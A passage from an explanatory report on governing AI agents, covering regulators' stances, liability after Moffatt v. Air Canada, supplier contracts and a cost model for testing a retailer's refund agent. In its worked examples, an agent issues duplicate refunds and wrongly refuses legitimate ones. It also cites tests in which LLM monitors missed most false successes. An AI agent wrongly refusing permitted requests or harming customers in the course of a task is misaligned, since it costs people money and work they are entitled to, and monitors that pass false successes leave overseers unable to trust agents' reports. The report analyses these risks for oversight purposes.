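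Financial regulators mostly apply existing duties to agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, first discussed the risks of agents in its December 2025 oversight report and reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A broker therefore can't excuse a breach by saying an agent committed it. In January, FINRA acknowledged questions about how firms' current supervision applies to tools that act without continuous human input, as Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* explains. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also relied on existing rules in its July 2026 review, Chmiel reported.

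US bank regulators amended their guidance on managing the risks of models to state that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI", according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Banks therefore can't simply use that guidance as a readiness test for agents.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets standards for financial regulators, proposed 12 non-binding practices in June 2026. It accepts that people can't continuously monitor every decision an agent makes, and recommends adding AI that monitors other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. AI monitors can keep up with the number of decisions, but LLM judges missed most of the false successes in Advani's tests. A firm that follows the advice should therefore measure what its monitor misses before relying on it.

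### Who pays for a mistake

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about the bereavement discount, is an early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

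The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action. But its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that charges a customer twice, since the company chose to give the agent access to payments. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations there likewise remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

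Whether the deployer can recover its loss from a supplier often depends on their contract. IMDA advises deployers to settle security duties, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. If the retailer's supplier guarantees only that the agent will be available, the retailer may have to bear the full $540,000 cost of the duplicate refunds.

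An agent's errors can also cost customers money. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 refunds of $80, customers lose $4,000 and the retailer keeps the money. Few people will sue over $80, so the threat of liability does little to prevent many small errors like these. The retailer should still include customers' losses in its calculation, because otherwise the agent will look cheaper the more refunds it wrongly refuses.

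### How strict to be

Strict thresholds have drawbacks too. Every month of further testing costs the retailer $46,800 in lost savings, and on some paths delay also harms the people who are waiting. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues reported that even agents that took minutes were ten times faster than people. One of these agents helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, so delaying its deployment could make patients wait longer.

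Staff make mistakes too. If the retailer's staff get 1% of requests wrong and each error costs $120, handling everything by hand costs $72,000 a month instead of $60,000. The total with the agent rises only from $13,200 to $14,400, because staff handle far fewer cases. If the retailer required perfection from the agent but accepted 100 staff errors a month, it would end up with more mistakes than if it used the agent.

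The argument for strictness is that an agent can repeat one error on every case it handles. The 10,000 requests are enough work for six or seven full-time employees. If one of them misreads the clearance code, the others may not, and a colleague may notice the mistake. Staff who all learned from the same faulty manual can share an error, but they spend six minutes on each case, while an agent can repeat the error hundreds of times before anyone arrives at work.

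How much testing is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a repeated error could cost. Three more months of testing would cost the retailer $140,400. If the duplicate-payment fault could cost $540,000, the extra testing would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of the fault by at least 26 percentage points. If daily checks limit the loss to $18,000, the testing would not be worth the delay even if it ruled out the fault. The retailer would do better to release the agent on a small share of refunds and spend the money on checks.

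This reasoning works for refunds because the retailer can put a price on each mistake and limit the total loss. It doesn't work for an agent that could expose medical records or delete the only copy of a database. If the deployer can't limit the loss from such a mistake, it should withhold the permission that makes the mistake possible, even if the agent has passed every test.
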